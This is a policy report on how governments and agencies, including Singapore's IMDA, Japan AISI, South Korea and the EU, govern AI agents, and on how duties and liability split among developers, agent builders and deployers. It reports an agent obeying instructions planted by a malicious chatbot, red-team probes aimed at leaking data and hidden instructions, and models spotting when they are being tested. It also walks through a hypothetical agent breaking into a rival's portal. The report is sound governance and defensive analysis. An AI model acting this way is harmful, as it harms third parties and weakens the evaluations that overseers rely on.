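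The two findings are compatible, because a person can have good written instructions and still contaminate the sample. The trial may also have been too small to detect a real effect, and the models are now more than a year old. Together the studies are strong evidence that AI helps novices plan and weaker evidence that it helps them finish the work. Neither study measured what an agent could do with automated laboratory equipment, which would remove some of the manual work that novices find difficult.

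### The international network

By 2024, several governments had set up AI institutes. Testing the same models separately risked duplicating work and producing results that nobody could compare, so in November of that year the governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

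In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the UK's role as coordinator. Members differ widely on safety policy but can agree more easily on measurement.

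The United States helped lead the network's first joint test but is not among the participants named in the two that followed. It remains a member, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST wrote in February 2026 that the meeting's preliminary consensus on automated evaluations reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft on benchmarks, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The United States therefore seems to influence the network more through written methods than through shared experiments.

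Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute too. The country is represented in the network only indirectly, through the EU. France is represented through the EU and is also a member in its own right, so Germany could perhaps become one too.

### The joint testing exercises

The network's first exercise, in November 2024, was a trial run on a single model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept for international testing. A second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

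The network's third exercise, published in July 2025 to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, focused on agents. The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The exercise had two strands. Singapore led one, which tested agents in several languages for leaks of sensitive information and fraud. The UK led the other, on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The participants took tasks from public benchmarks and ran them on both open-weight and closed models. Their main aim was to find out how to test agents, so the exercise did not rank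 models or estimate misuse risk. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also describes the exercise as a way for members to align their approaches.

Agents are harder than chatbots to test consistently across languages and laboratories. In a hypothetical example, evaluators in Nairobi and Tokyo ask the same office agent, in Kiswahili and Japanese respectively, to send a customer's file to a stranger. The agent refuses the Japanese request. It agrees to the Kiswahili one but misreads the customer's name and never finds the file. If the evaluators record only whether the file was sent, both runs count as safe. To see the difference, they have to read the agent's steps, and a speaker of each language has to check whether the translation caused the error. The two laboratories also need to give the agent the same tools, time limits and number of attempts, or differences in their results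 may come from the test settings.

The results are of little use for judging today's agents, since the models date from 2025 or earlier. Public benchmarks made it easy for nine participants to run the same tasks, but developers could have trained their models on the benchmarks. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and that month published a best-practice document that does not cover agent evaluations. No fourth joint exercise on agents is known as of early December.

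### The International AI Safety Report 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the widest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts wrote it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Like the network's documents, it is not binding. The experts found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in cyber operations, but they couldn't say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. They were particularly concerned about agents because people have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake causes harm. They also found that tests before release had become less reliable as models got better at telling a test from real use.

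The report distinguished cyberattacks in which people still made the main decisions, such as the 2025 espionage campaign, from attacks that an AI agent carries out alone from beginning to end. It found no reported case of the second kind. The attack on Zero Energy doesn't count as one, because the company was fictional and nobody was defending it. But ten months after the report, two models with their safeguards off could carry out most of such an attack for a few hundred dollars.

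## What guidance have Singapore, Japan, South Korea and China issued?

Singapore helped lead the international network's joint test of agents in 2025, and Japan took part. Both have also written voluntary guidance for companies at home, which deals mostly with accidents and security. Singapore has a framework specifically for agents, while Japan added agents to its general guides in 2026. South Korea has a binding law with safety duties for the largest models. China's main safety framework is also voluntary, but it lists deliberate misuse as a risk.

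### Singapore's framework

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented, and updated it on 5 June.

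IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Much of the advice, such as giving agents minimal access and requiring human approval for irreversible actions, matches what six security agencies from other countries published in May 2026. IMDA gives more detail on how to judge a proposed use and test an agent, and includes case studies from companies.

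### Judging an agent before use

IMDA starts with an agent's action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. For example, one software agent might search any file and diagnose faults as it sees fit, but have no permission to change anything. Another might edit files and browse the web, but need a person's approval at each step. An agent that uses an ordinary computer and browser has an unusually large action-space because it can do almost anything a person can do with them.

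The organisation then considers how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. The table summarises IMDA's factors.

| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Severity | Summarising internal meetings | Making financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Severity | Public information only | Customers' personal data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions |
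| Scope of actions | Severity | Reading a database | Changing the database, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Severity | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the company |
| Access to outside systems | Both | An internal knowledge base | The open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Choosing every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced policy on sharing data |
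| Outside supplier | Likelihood | An agent built in-house | A vendor's agent that the company can't inspect |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to one another |

The severity factors work well for misuse too, since a dishonest user can do more damage with an agent that has more access. The likelihood factors are less useful because they mostly predict mistakes and attacks by outsiders. The likelihood of deliberate misuse depends more on who can use the agent, what they could gain and whether they would be caught. IMDA's list includes none of these. For example, a payment agent that follows a simple procedure would seem unlikely to fail under IMDA's factors, even if hundreds of employees could use it to steal.

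In one of the case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

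Dayos treats password resets as low-risk because staff can reverse them, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. But if an impostor gets the agent to reset an employee's password and then copies her files, nobody can reverse the theft. Dayos audits a sample of these requests every two weeks, which could be too late. Unless the agent reliably checks who is asking, a company worried about misuse should put password resets in a higher tier.

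IMDA accepts that some risk will remain after an organisation has limited what the agent can do. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Limiting tools and permissions

IMDA prefers that organisations enforce limits in software rather than rely on instructions that a model might not follow. If a coding agent doesn't need web search, the organisation should block the tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. When a limit depends on a model's judgement, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

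In May, IMDA applied this advice to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through chat services such as Telegram. OpenClaw had launched with few security controls. IMDA advised companies not to run it unmodified on systems that handle sensitive data or payments, and to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access.

Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. People generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

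That rule would help with the "confused deputy" problem in the security agencies' May guidance, where an employee got an update agent to delete firewall logs. The request would have failed if the agent had been limited to the employee's permissions while working for that employee. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not handle such arrangements well. They usually give fixed permissions to one user, but an agent may work for several people with different rights, or create other agents to do parts of a task.

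Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses stricter limits for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and the maximum total it can transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives salaries or bank details.

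These limits apply to a dishonest user as much as to a faulty agent. But the ceiling is total base salary plus a margin, so a fraud that fits within the margin might get past it. The system also relies on the director to set the ceiling honestly.

### Testing the whole workflow

IMDA advises organisations to test whether an agent:

- completes the task accurately
- follows procedures and asks for approval when it should
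- calls the right tools, in the right order, with the right inputs and permissions
- copes with errors and unusual cases

Evaluators should check each step an agent takes as well as the final output. For example, an agent might pay an invoice correctly but open the whole payroll file along the way, which would go unnoticed if evaluators checked only the payment.

Checking each step also helps evaluators find the cause of a failure. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is

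0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of runs will contain a mistake, even though every step looks reliable when tested separately.

IMDA recommends running tests many times on varied data to find rare behaviour, particularly where the consequences would be serious, but it doesn't say how many runs are enough. If an agent does something harmful in 1 run out of 200, an evaluator needs about 600 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs could be expensive for a long task, so a company might reserve tests this large for the most harmful actions.

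Organisations should also test agents together. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks large refunds. Each could pass its own test and still conflict with the other. Evaluators can also check how the other agents react when an attacker compromises one.

Google and three Singapore agencies tried some of these methods on agents that operate a computer. In one test, an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its recorded reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had been given. In another test, evaluators built a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies, and the agent sometimes followed them and opened arbitrary web addresses.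 Neither test shows what a malicious user could do with the agent, because the first failure was accidental and the second was caused by hijacking.

### Monitoring after deployment

Because tests can't cover every situation, IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, first gave coding agents only to its own staff in October 2025. It kept the agents away from critical systems and didn't let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, while it prepared central logging and a list of approved connections for a wider release.

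IMDA says organisations should log a running agent's actions and set alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts or too many repeated tool calls. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but serious ones may require stopping the agent until someone has looked at them. IMDA also wants logs that nobody can delete, and systems that refuse an action by default if the person who should approve it is unreachable.

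Alerts like these could catch a clumsy insider, but probably not someone who commits fraud within their normal permissions.

IMDA's advice on checking the people who approve actions may be more useful against fraud. IMDA suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ markedly from their colleagues', which could reveal a corrupt approver as well as a careless one. It also recommends tracking how often people reject an agent's requests and how long they take to decide. If a supervisor rejects only 2 of 1,000 requests, the agent may be very good or the supervisor may have stopped reading them. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a request that should be rejected.

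An agent's risk can also change after release, so IMDA advises organisations to define what triggers a new review, such as an updated model, a changed tool or unusual behaviour. A small change to a prompt might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one.

### The Cyber Security Agency's guidance

IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) for security threats. In 2024, CSA published general guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of practical measures. CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a page dated 17 June, presents an addendum on agents for public consultation. The addendum is for system owners, the people responsible for an AI system in their organisation. Like the framework, it is not legally binding.

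IMDA recommends the addendum for guidance on threat modelling and taint tracing. Threat modelling means working out the specific sequence of steps an attacker might take. Taint tracing means following untrusted data through a system to see what it could affect. For example, an office agent might summarise a stranger's email and store the summary in its memory, which a second agent later reads before running code. The trace would show that the stranger could influence the code, even though the second agent never opens the email.

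Taint tracing works best against hijacking because it starts with data the organisation doesn't trust. An employee's instructions would normally count as trusted, so to use the method against insiders, the organisation would have to treat some of those instructions as untrusted and see which tools they could reach.

### How far Singapore covers deliberate misuse

IMDA lists five types of harmful outcome: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. Misuse by the agent's own user isn't among them. An action is "unauthorised" if the agent exceeded its permissions or skipped an approval, so fraud that an authorised user ordered might not count.

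Even so, one case study comes close to a misuse test. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether employees could get its internal agent to reveal information they had no right to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually worked towards forbidden subjects. For example, a property user asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those authorised users received. They also gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

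IMDA presents this as a test for data leaks, but the testers behaved much as a dishonest employee would. A company could use the same design to test for other kinds of misuse, such as by asking an agent to change a supplier's bank details from an account that isn't authorized to change them. The company would still need a separate test for authorized users who abuse their access.

The framework doesn't cover marginal risk or criminals who build their own agents. This makes sense because the guidance is meant for companies that deploy agents, and those companies can control only their own systems.

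### Japan's evaluation and red-teaming guides

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) first published its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* in September 2024 and extended it to cover AI agents in version 1.20, on 7 July 2026. The guide is a voluntary reference, mainly for managers at organisations that develop AI or provide AI systems. Japan AISI lists version 1.20 only in Japanese.

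To prepare the update, Japan AISI took more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 publications and sorted them by impact and by the part of an agent they involved. It then added questions about agents to most of its ten existing evaluation areas and created a new category, "observation and control", for risks specific to agents. The table gives some examples.

| Area | What evaluators should ask |
|---|---|
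| Security | Can the agent reach only the information and tools it needs? |
| Explainability | Can people see when its goal changes, or when information is lost or invented over several steps? |
| Robustness | Are its outputs consistent through several exchanges with other agents? |
| Autonomous behaviour (new) | Can people observe and control high-risk tasks defined in advance, such as deleting files or gaining higher permissions? |
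| Interaction with outside systems (new) | Does it avoid sending harmful requests or leaking information? |

In its guide, Japan AISI covers misuse more directly than IMDA does. Under the guide, evaluators should check whether a system controls harmful output, such as information about terrorism or crime, and whether people could cause harm by using it for something other than its proper purpose. Since March 2025, the guide has also included a check of whether the system refuses requests to write or run potentially harmful code.

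The additions on agents do less to extend this. Under improper use, Japan AISI highlights the example of whether users are told that an agent is a machine and that they may become emotionally dependent on it. This concern is reasonable but has little to do with crime. The question about harmful requests is more relevant, because an agent that attacks another company's network would fail it whether or not its user had ordered the attack.

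The guide's scope also limits how well evaluators can use it to measure misuse. It mainly covers direct effects on a system's users and on the networks, databases and services the system connects to. Many victims of misuse, such as people who receive fraudulent messages, fall outside both groups. Japan AISI took some indirect effects of agents into account but did not extend the evaluation to society as a whole.

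Japan AISI recommends repeating evaluations and says experts who didn't work on the system, including outsiders, can make them more objective. Its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* explains how to organise attacks on a system and gives examples of the documents a red team should produce. Japan AISI cites misuse and abuse of AI as one reason for writing it. The current version, 1.10, dates from 31 March 2025, more than a year before the evaluation guide covered agents.

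The institute also offers free software for applying both guides. Japan AISI (2026) reports releasing it as open source in September 2025. The original release came before the questions about agents, so a company using the software for an agent should check which version of the guide the software follows.

### Japan's guidelines for business

Japan's communications and industry ministries publish broader voluntary advice, the AI Guidelines for Business. According to the Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), the ministries first issued the guidelines in April 2024 to promote innovation while keeping AI safe and reliable, and treat them as a "living document". The ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026 (Kitahama Partners, *Newsletter (AI, Blockchain, IoT)*, 2026).

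Agents were one reason for the update. In a briefing on 12 March, the ministries reported that their expert advisers wanted the guidelines to explain the risks that agents and AI-controlled machines create, and what each kind of organisation should do about them. The advisers also asked whether the division of roles still matched how companies work. But they warned that the guidelines were getting long, which could deter small businesses and local governments. Japan AISI's guide is more practical than the guidelines for a company that wants to test a particular agent.

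### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Unlike the Singaporean and Japanese guidance, it is binding.

The Act's safety duty for the largest models applies above 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a threshold set by the government. California and New York use the same figure, which is ten times the EU's. A company whose system exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

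This duty is broad enough to cover deliberate misuse, but the Act doesn't require a specific misuse test. The EU's Code of Practice is much more precise about which risks to assess and how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's abilities. The Korean penalties are also small. A company that ignores a ministry order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

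The Act has no separate category for agents, but it defines AI systems as having varying degrees of autonomy, which is broad enough to include them. An agent could also come under the rules for "high-impact" AI, which apply to sensitive uses such as hiring, whatever the size of the model. *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a guideline on these rules, sets out five duties and includes a worked example for hiring. The duties are managing risks, explaining results, protecting users, providing human supervision and keeping safety records.

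These duties could therefore apply to an agent that screens job applicants, even if its model is small. A coding agent built on the same model might be subject to neither set of duties, although it would probably be more useful to a criminal.

### China's safety framework

China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, a year after the first version. CNCERT, the national centre for responding to cyber emergencies, led the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework isn't legally binding.

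It covers AI in general and divides the risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and wider effects on society. The risks include deliberate misuse, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks, and the danger that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also include loss of control, which is closer to the control incidents that US agencies described a year later.

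The framework pairs risks with countermeasures, but it doesn't include a detailed test for agents or a way to calculate marginal risk. A company could use it to decide which harms to consider, but would need other methods to measure how much its agent adds to them. The framework dates from September 2025, so it may not reflect any rules that Chinese regulators have made for agents since then.

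## How is responsibility divided between developers and deployers?

Singapore's IMDA addressed its framework to companies that deploy agents, while the EU places its heaviest duties on companies that train models. Many agents involve both kinds of company, plus a third that built the agent. A hypothetical case shows which company each government expects to prevent misuse, and where one company needs information from another to do its part.

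### One break-in, three companies

A developer trains a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and sells access to it. A second firm, the agent builder, puts the model in a scaffold and sells the result as a coding agent with a command line, a browser and open internet access. A logistics company deploys the agent for its 300 programmers.

One of the programmers wants a rival company's price list. He tells the agent that the rival's customer portal belongs to his own company, and asks it to find security flaws, prove that they are real and download whatever they expose. The agent breaks in and copies the list.

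Each company has different evidence of this. The developer's servers process the request, but the developer probably doesn't know who typed it or who owns the portal. The agent builder may be able to see every command the agent ran. The logistics company knows the employee's name and job, and which web addresses belong to it. The rival sees an intrusion from the logistics company's network and may never learn that an agent was involved.

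The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2025 draft on misuse, AI 800-1, distinguished unauthorised access to a model, such as stealing a copy, from unauthorised use, in which someone with legitimate access breaks the rules. The employee's break-in is unauthorised use because he had a valid account, so protecting the model from theft would not have stopped him.

### Who should do what

The table applies each set of rules or guidance to this case.

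| | US misuse draft, AI 800-1 | Security guidance, May 2026 | Key practices, October 2026 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee the use | Developer first; builder and deployer start from what it shares | Builder when designing the agent; deployer before introducing it | Nobody, because the employee ordered the break-in | Developer, for large-scale attacks | Deployer |
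| Test for it | Developer, with help from outside evaluators | Builder before release; builder and deployer during use | Nobody; the tests concern containment | Developer, with the scaffolds it can foresee | Deployer |
| Restrict the tools | Builder or deployer | Builder limits the tools; deployer limits the permissions | Whoever trains or tests the agent, and perhaps the deployer | Nobody specifically | Deployer |
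| Watch the logs | Developer, builder and deployer | Builder provides the logs; both watch them | Whoever trains or tests the agent, and perhaps the deployer | Developer, as far as it can see | Deployer |
| Report the event | Developer; users and the public can also report it | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Developer, if the incident is serious enough | No duty to report outside the company |

Only the EU column contains legal duties. The rest is voluntary.

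### Why the answers differ

The U.S. AI Safety Institute put developers first but also suggested steps for eight other groups:

- Cloud companies and other compute providers can protect models from theft.
- Platforms that host models can set terms of service and watch for misuse.
- Companies that adapt a model, build applications on it or deploy it can add safeguards and monitoring.
- App stores and similar platforms can set terms for applications and report misuse.
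- Outside evaluators and auditors can check developers' work and help define standards.
- Academics can develop better safeguards and ways to measure risk.
- Government agencies can study secret threats and enforce the law.
- Users and the public can report misuse and flaws.

The third group includes both the agent builder and the logistics company, so the institute advises both to start from what the developer tells them, then concentrate on safeguards and monitoring. It does not say which of them should turn off the agent's open internet access, and each could reasonably expect the other to do it.

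In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies divided the work more finely, splitting their advice into four stages and naming the main audience for each. The design advice is for agent developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the deployment and operation advice is for vendors and operators. In this case the agent builder is both developer and vendor, so it has work at all four stages, while the logistics company, as the operator, has work at the last two. There is little advice specifically for a company that only trains the underlying model.

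Under this division, the builder would restrict the agent to an approved list of tools and build in comprehensive logging by default. The logistics company would set permissions, add a list of forbidden actions and monitor the agent. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against company policy before the first agent starts them. That check might not have caught the employee, because testing the company's own portal is a legitimate task. To catch the employee, the second agent would also have needed a list of what the company owns.

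Under the October practices, the break-in would not be a control incident, because a person told the agent to do it. But NIST, NSA and CISA quote a federal definition of a cybersecurity incident that includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, so the logistics company could handle the break-in under its ordinary security procedures. If the agent had then attacked the rival's payment supplier without being told to, the second attack could be a control incident. The company would then have two kinds of incident from the same evening, possibly handled by different teams.

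In the EU, the developer has to evaluate its model for systemic risk. A company that builds an agent on that model takes on a developer's duties only if it changes the model substantially. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, the main test is whether the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need further training on about 6.7 trillion to exceed that threshold. Adapting it to a company's code might take a few billion tokens, and adding a scaffold takes no training, so most agent builders will never come close.

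The AI Act requires some deployers to keep logs, arrange human oversight and tell suppliers about serious incidents. These duties are part of the postponed rules for high-risk systems, and a coding agent would not normally count as high-risk anyway, so the logistics company has no duty under the Act to watch its logs.

The EU developer's duty to consider cyberattacks also covers only large-scale, sophisticated ones, not the theft of one price list. The developer's evaluation might still reveal the ability the employee used, because many larger attacks include breaking into a portal.

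IMDA gives the deployer nearly every task, even though the deployer in this case, a logistics company, built neither the agent nor the model. IMDA advises such companies to use contracts to set out what their suppliers must do. A bank with a strong negotiating position can do this, but a small firm usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### The argument for placing duties on developers

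The U.S. AI Safety Institute focused first on developers because they know the most about how a model works and what it can do, can reduce risks early in a way that helps every later product, and control others' initial access to the model.

The second reason is partly that deployers testing separately would mostly repeat one another's work. Suppose 2,000 companies deploy agents built on one model, and each spends 40 hours testing whether the model can break into a web portal. Together they spend 80,000 hours. The model's developer could run a much better evaluation in 5,000 hours and share the result. It could also test a version without safeguards, which its customers generally can't get.

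Developers can also act against a dishonest customer. In the invented case, the logistics company's management had no part in the break-in. If a manager had ordered it, the company's own permissions and approvals would not have stopped it, because the people who set them would have wanted the attack to succeed. Only the developer or the agent builder could have refused the request or closed the account.

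A developer can't foresee every product, and the institute noted that developers may share responsibility with the companies that use their models. A developer that tests its model with a command line may not know that a customer's scaffold splits large attacks into small requests. Developers also have a commercial reason not to look too hard for misuse, since stricter refusals can drive away honest programmers.

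### The argument for placing duties on deployers

The security agencies wrote in their May guidance that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk". The logistics company chooses those privileges. It could have let the agent edit code but kept it off the open internet, which would have prevented this break-in however capable the model was. Johnson reports that the October practices likewise direct security teams to assess the software around a model, the computer it runs on and the wider network. In an office, the deployer often controls the computer and the network.

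Deployers also have context that developers lack. Suppose a developer's filter examines 1 million security-related sessions a week, of which 100 are criminal. If the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The developer would need a large staff to check them or would have to annoy thousands of honest customers. The logistics company could instead allow the agent to test only addresses on its own list of systems, which would stop it from testing the rival's portal.

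When an employee uses a company's agent to steal a rival's prices, the rival suffers the harm and the company may even gain. The company therefore has weaker reasons to prevent this than to stop its agent from leaking its own secrets, which it has strong reasons to do. Voluntary guidance for deployers is thus likely to work better against hijacking than against misuse by employees. Many deployers also have no security specialists.

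Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different tasks. Developers are better placed to measure what a model can do and train it to refuse, while deployers can more easily limit permissions and recognise an unusual target. The builder is the easiest of the three to overlook, though its default settings may matter most. If the builder had shipped the agent with internet access restricted to an approved list, each customer would have had to choose to widen that access. The May guidance covers the builder's role best. AI 800-1 merges it with the deployer's, and the EU's evaluation duty usually leaves it out.

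This division only works if each company does its share. If the developer assumes that deployers will restrict the agent's internet access, and the deployers assume that the model will refuse criminal requests, nobody stops the employee. The May guidance partly addresses this problem by advising against relying on any single security measure. Some duplication is worthwhile because one company's failure is then not enough to allow misuse.

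### Duties that depend on someone else's information

Several of these tasks require information that another company can keep to itself.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to test a model again once it is part of a larger system. When someone else builds that system, the builder has no general duty to show the developer its scaffold, so the developer may not know what the agent will be able to do. The EU Code of Practice raises the same problem because it requires developers to test with tools and scaffolds like those they expect people to use. To form that expectation, a developer can study its own products and public ones, or require builders to disclose their plans as a condition of access. A developer that does none of this can truthfully report that it didn't foresee the use.

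To choose sensible defaults, the builder needs the developer's test results on what the model can do. A builder that learned the model could break into 40% of poorly maintained web portals would have a strong reason to restrict internet access. The institute recommended that developers publish the steps that builders and deployers should take, and share details of their risk management "as appropriate". It accepted that developers might withhold sensitive threat profiles. Attackers could misuse such details, but a builder could act on a short warning without them.

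Under EU law, a developer must document its model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on the model, though the developer can protect trade secrets. The logistics company has no equivalent right against the developer because it bought a finished agent. The full safety report, which contains the most useful test results, goes to the AI Office.

A developer that sees a suspicious session may need the deployer to identify the user. The institute suggested that developers ask the channels that distribute their models to monitor for misuse and share information about this monitoring. A channel can refuse and may have good reasons to, since the logs can contain trade secrets and employees' personal data. The institute itself advised developers to protect users' privacy while monitoring. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their requests.

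A deployer's staff can review an agent's actions only if the developer has made the agent record them. The May guidance warns that tools may operate outside a system's monitoring, so a complete log of the agent's messages could still omit what a tool did. Before buying an agent, a careful deployer would ask for a sample log and check whether its staff could reconstruct a test attack from it.

Under the EU Code, the developer's reporting deadline starts when it learns that its model was involved. Suppose an employee of a logistics company misuses an AI agent against a rival. The rival doesn't know the developer's model was involved, and the logistics company has no general duty to tell the developer. If the company quietly dismisses the employee, the deadline may never start. A rule requiring deployers to notify developers of serious misuse would fix this, though deployers would then be reporting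 evidence against themselves.

Reporting channels for outsiders, like those the October practices recommend for control incidents, would help if victims of misuse knew which company to contact. The rival could identify the logistics company from its network address but would need that company's help to identify the builder and the developer.

The US government has recognised that the division of responsibility is unclear. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's workshop in May, traces NIST's work on AI incidents to the 2025 AI Action Plan, which told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into incident response standards. In November, NIST still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters it had to clarify. Until it does, contracts are the most practical way to fill the gaps. The logistics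 company could require the builder to supply full logs and warn it about dangerous capabilities, and the builder could require the same warnings from the developer.

### Liability in the United States

The employee faces the clearest legal risk, and Executive Order 14409 makes cases like his a priority for federal prosecutors. His employer could also be prosecuted, because US law can hold a company criminally responsible for what an employee does as part of his job and at least partly to benefit the company. Stealing a competitor's prices might qualify, though the company would argue that it had forbidden such conduct.

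The rival will probably want compensation as well. The main federal statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows many victims to sue the person who broke in. But the Act doesn't cover claims for negligent software design, so it offers the rival little against a developer or builder whose only fault was a weak safeguard. The executive order doesn't help either, because according to its text in the Federal Register, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or "any other person".

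The rival's remaining claims would fall under state law. The logistics company may have to pay for its employee's wrongdoing if he acted within the scope of his job. The rival could also sue the developer or the builder for negligence, and would have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. But courts often decline to hold a company liable for someone else's crime unless the crime was foreseeable, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

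Guidance matters most for reasonable care and foreseeability. The rival could cite the insider scenario in the May guidance as evidence that the builder and deployer should have expected something similar, and the agencies' advice on permissions and logs to show what a careful company would do. A defendant that had followed this advice could cite it as evidence of its own care. The guidance wouldn't be conclusive for either side, because American courts have long held that common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the question. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also state that their guidance is not legal advice.

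AI 800-1 would probably carry less weight because it is an unfinished draft, but a developer that followed it would still create important evidence. Suppose the developer's threat profiles included an employee using a coding agent against a competitor. The competitor's lawyers could argue that the developer knew of the danger, while the developer could argue that it had studied the danger and responded sensibly. A company that wrote nothing down would avoid the first argument but be unable to make the second. Companies therefore have some reason to keep their analysis vague, which is a drawback of relying on voluntary documentation.

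Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, a state AI law, so the rival couldn't sue for a breach of it. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was more to blame, and in this case all three would blame the employee.

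The May guidance advises organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for their agents in their own policies. The logistics company's staff then know which manager is accountable for the coding agent, which helps the company respond quickly. The policy doesn't limit what the rival can claim, because the rival never agreed to it. Similarly, contracts between the three companies can settle who finally bears the cost, but they can't take away an outsider's right to sue.

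### Liability in the European Union

A developer that breaches Article 55 can be fined, but the money goes to public funds, not to the victim. To get compensation, the rival has to use other laws, mostly national ones. In some member states, a victim can sue over the breach of a rule meant to protect people like them. No court is known to have decided whether Article 55 is such a rule. Following the Code of Practice would help a developer show that it had taken care, but would not protect it from every claim.

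The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't negligent. The builder of an agent could be liable if the agent is defective, and the model's developer could be liable if the model inside it is defective. A court deciding whether a product was defective would consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the relevant safety requirements. The court would presume a defect if the manufacturer had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, but not if it had only departed from voluntary guidance.

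The directive also addresses some of the problems in the invented case. A third person's contribution to the damage, such as the employee's, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results and logs that it had no duty to share before.

However, the rival can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. If the agent had also wiped family photographs that the rival's customers stored on the portal, those customers might have a claim against the builder or the developer. They would still have to show that a product was defective, and an agent that tests security on request may be working as its builder intended.

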